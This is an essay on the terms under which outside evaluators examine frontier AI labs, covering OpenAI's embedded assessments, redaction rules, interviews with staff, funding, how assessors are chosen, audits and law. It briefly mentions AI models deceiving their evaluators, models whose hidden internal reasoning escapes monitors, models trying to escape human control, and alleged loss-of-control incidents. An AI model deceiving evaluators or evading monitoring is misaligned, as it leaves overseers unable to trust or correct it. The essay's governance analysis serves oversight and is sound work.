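OpenAI has no tiers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, its November announcement of work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, describes a different scope and access for each group.

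Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one agreement in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff will examine how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. They will read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, pays for computing but not for the work, and may request redactions. Transluce controls the rest of the report and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused.

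Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. Outsiders can't test those models, so these are the results the public most needs from an evaluator with special access. Transluce will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It also wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Altman had promised something close to an employee's access, and critics noticed that assessors got less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its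 own safety commitments. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, which was also true when Altman made the promise in September. It said it expects to deepen these relationships, and it plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord. By early December none of them appeared to have published terms for embedded evaluators.

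### When the secret is the evidence

Companies have good reasons to review what evaluators publish. An evaluator who tests safeguards learns how to get round them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that someone who can see the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word can work out some details of its size and design. They also warn that people who review several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. METR has reported two security incidents this year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

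Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and list precautions from other industries, such as temporary accounts, escorts and supervised reading rooms. These measures guard against theft and carelessness but do not settle what an evaluator may deliberately publish. That question is harder because the same fact can be both a trade secret and decisive for judging risk.

Suppose a company redesigns its model so that more of the model's reasoning happens in internal activity that nobody can read. Rivals would want to know about the change, and an assessor would need to know because monitors that read the model's reasoning would miss more. Anthropic puts model architecture off limits even to METR, so METR might notice the effects of such a change in the model's transcripts but could not look up the cause.

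METR's early-November estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models is an example of this problem. The work began before the tiers and was separate from them. METR states in the opening paragraph of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even if that evidence would help other developers go faster, anyone who wants to predict whether the acceleration will continue needs to know its cause. A single lucky discovery might give a one-time boost, whereas AI systems that do more of the research each month could keep speeding it up.

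The need to keep secrets from rivals doesn't justify every omission. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the report, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was true as a best guess, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. Writing "roughly two" would not have shown rivals how to achieve the speed-up, so the need to keep its causes secret can't justify being vague about its size.

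An evaluator who has seen all the evidence can vouch for a conclusion, but that is less reassuring when the evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even a perfectly independent evaluator is a poor substitute for published evidence. Cotra's reasoning is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so any verdict rests partly on judgement, and the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on judgements that nobody else can examine.

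### Limits on deletion

A closed list of grounds for redaction can prevent the crudest kind of influence, in which a company removes a finding because it is embarrassing, but only if the grounds are narrow. The open letter's wording, "critical interests in intellectual property", could probably cover everything that Anthropic removed in November. OpenAI agreed with Apollo not to request a redaction simply because a finding was unfavourable, but it may remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and some of that evidence will also be unfavourable.

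Someone therefore has to settle disputes. Transluce can take its objections to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the foundation's board. METR can object publicly to Anthropic's redactions. Neither arrangement lets a person outside the company, such as a retired judge or a government scientist bound to secrecy, read the disputed passage and make the final decision.

The evaluator's right to say that a redaction matters addresses the problem of companies withholding evidence. The company gives up little, because the evaluator reveals only that a gap exists. METR's November report included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The right is more useful if the evaluator can also say whether the missing evidence is favorable or unfavorable, because readers otherwise don't know whether to worry more or less. METR did this in October, when it wrote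 that withheld examples made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker.

Neither rule covers edits to tone or emphasis, which leave no visible gap in the report. Only publishing the draft alongside the final version, as METR did with one of its reviews of Anthropic, lets every reader see those edits. Transluce's arrangement with the board's committee is a weaker substitute because only a few people with authority over the company can compare the public report with the full one.

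### Talking to staff alone

Interviews with employees can reveal worries that don't appear in documents, or tests that nobody ran, so they can help evaluators detect withheld information they would otherwise miss. "They help you find your blind spots," Von Arx said of employees. But an interview is much less useful if the company picks the employee or learns what the employee said.

OpenAI keeps some control over whom Apollo can talk to and what it can publish. It approves a list of employees who may talk to Apollo, and Apollo can ask for more names. If an employee who is not on the list approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

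The confirmation rule has a sensible purpose, since a company should be able to challenge claims from an employee who may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But it also shows OpenAI which conversations produced an awkward finding. According to thezvi, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration, and all three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, their colleagues might well say less to an assessor.

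A better rule would let the evaluator interview anyone alone, then put the resulting claims to the company without naming the source. The company could still correct mistakes, but the evaluator would decide whether the corrections were convincing.

### Who pays, who chooses and who can end it

Paying evaluators from a common fund would remove one form of pressure. Every large developer would contribute to the fund, and a body that none of them controlled would pay the evaluators. An evaluator that earns 40% of its income from one developer risks losing that income if it publishes a harsh report. With a common fund, its income wouldn't depend on what its reports concluded.

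This would help METR less than it would help a small firm. METR is funded by donations, and in August it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. It needs access from developers, which money can't replace. Donations also bring influence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many evaluators grew out of the same philanthropy, nominally concerned with existential risk, and share staff and advisers. For example, a METR board member was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Such donors seem more likely to favour alarm than reassurance, so their influence could work against the companies. Bak-Coleman also dismisses predictions that AI will destroy humanity as "crank claims". The evaluators' funding can't prove that, but the overlap is a fair reason to want evaluators with other backgrounds as well.

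The choice of assessor can distort a result even when every assessor is honest. Suppose five evaluators differ in strictness, so that on a borderline model they would object with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. If a lottery picks one, the chance of an objection is 50%. A company that knows their habits can pick the most lenient and cut the chance to 10%. Requiring two evaluators helps even if the company picks both, because the chance that at least one of the two most lenient objects is

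1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37.

That assumes they judge independently. Two evaluators with the same donors and outlook would add less.

Companies currently choose which assessors to admit. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A company may have a good reason to refuse a particular assessor, such as a conflict of interest, and OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff covers that. But a company can have the right to object to an assessor without also having the right to choose one.

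Goodfire is a useful test case for the open letter's rule against other business ties. It will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of its work. thezvi wrote that this looked a lot like contract work. The work may be valuable, but the public should not count it as an outside check in the way that METR's is.

Retaliation is the hardest pressure to forbid, because a company can decline to invite an evaluator back without giving a reason. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said of evaluators' privileged access, "They know that it comes at a cost." Protection against lawsuits helps only with visible retaliation. Access for a fixed term of several years would help more, since one unfavorable report could not end it. The companies' idea of barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once would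 protect secrets, but it would also make evaluators more vulnerable to retaliation, because they would have nowhere else to go if their only host stopped working with them.

### Audits and the law

*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, is the fullest proposal for replacing these private bargains. Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. The paper proposes four levels of audit, graded by how much confidence they justify. The first matches the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which the paper recommends that the leading developers adopt soon, auditors see more non-public information and look at the whole company. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet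 knows how to do this. If audits were labeled by level, readers could see how far an "independent" conclusion rests on the company's word.

The proposal would also set standard terms for auditors, so that companies could not choose a lenient one, and require cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. Companies could correct factual errors through a set procedure. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as an American oversight board does for accounting firms. Many of the authors work for organisations that would perform or promote these audits, so they have an interest in increasing demand for them. The proposal does not settle who should pay for the audits.

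The European Union's code of practice already requires the companies that sign it to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes. The code leaves "appropriate" access largely undefined. Charnock and colleagues suggest three levels, from sending the model questions, through seeing some of its internal workings, to full access that includes retraining it. The time allowed also varies, from less than a week for two outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to more than 20 working days for some assessments. The three access levels describe only what an evaluator can examine, so an evaluator with full access might still need permission to publish findings.

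In the United States, Illinois has gone furthest towards compulsory audits. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. A company with bad news will no longer be able to skip the audit and let outsiders assume it just hasn't arranged one. But the developer still commissions the auditor, the public sees only a summary, and a company can comply with its rules while its models remain dangerous.

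Courts can order companies to produce records that no evaluator can demand. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If the case goes ahead, the state can seek documents and testimony without OpenAI's consent. But lawsuits are slow and begin only after something has gone wrong.

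### What newsrooms and analysts can do now

Reporters and analysts can adopt some of these protections without waiting for a company or legislature to act. METR's November report opens by stating who could delete what, and a newspaper could disclose its own conditions of access in two sentences: "The company gave us its safety report two days early, on condition that we showed it to nobody. A press officer sat in on our interview."

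A reporter bound by an embargo on a document can still consult experts. Before a launch, the reporter can ask a biologist, without mentioning any company, what a convincing trial of AI help with weapons would have to report. The answer would probably include the number of novices, the tasks they attempted and how much the AI improved their results. The reporter can then ask the company for those details, which TIME's readers lacked for Claude Opus 4. An editor can also refuse any embargo that forbids outside comment on a safety claim, and schedule a second article for the following week, when experts have read the documents.

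Reporters should print the questions that went unanswered. Readers learn more from "The company would not say how many attempts the demonstration took" than from another quotation about how impressive it was. Reporters should also say who set the scope of an evaluator's report and who had the right to redact it, which journalists often leave out when they call such reports independent.

Regulation FD does not require a company to disclose a bad safety result that investors would not consider important, so analysts can ask about safety tests on public earnings calls, where a refusal is on the record. In their notes, they can list what managers declined to discuss and say whether a favourable view of a model's safety relies on anything the company did not write.

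Whoever adopts these habits first risks losing a company's next exclusive to a reporter who discloses fewer conditions. Disney ended its ban on the Los Angeles Times because critics at several outlets acted together. Newsrooms that cover AI could likewise agree on a standard note about access.
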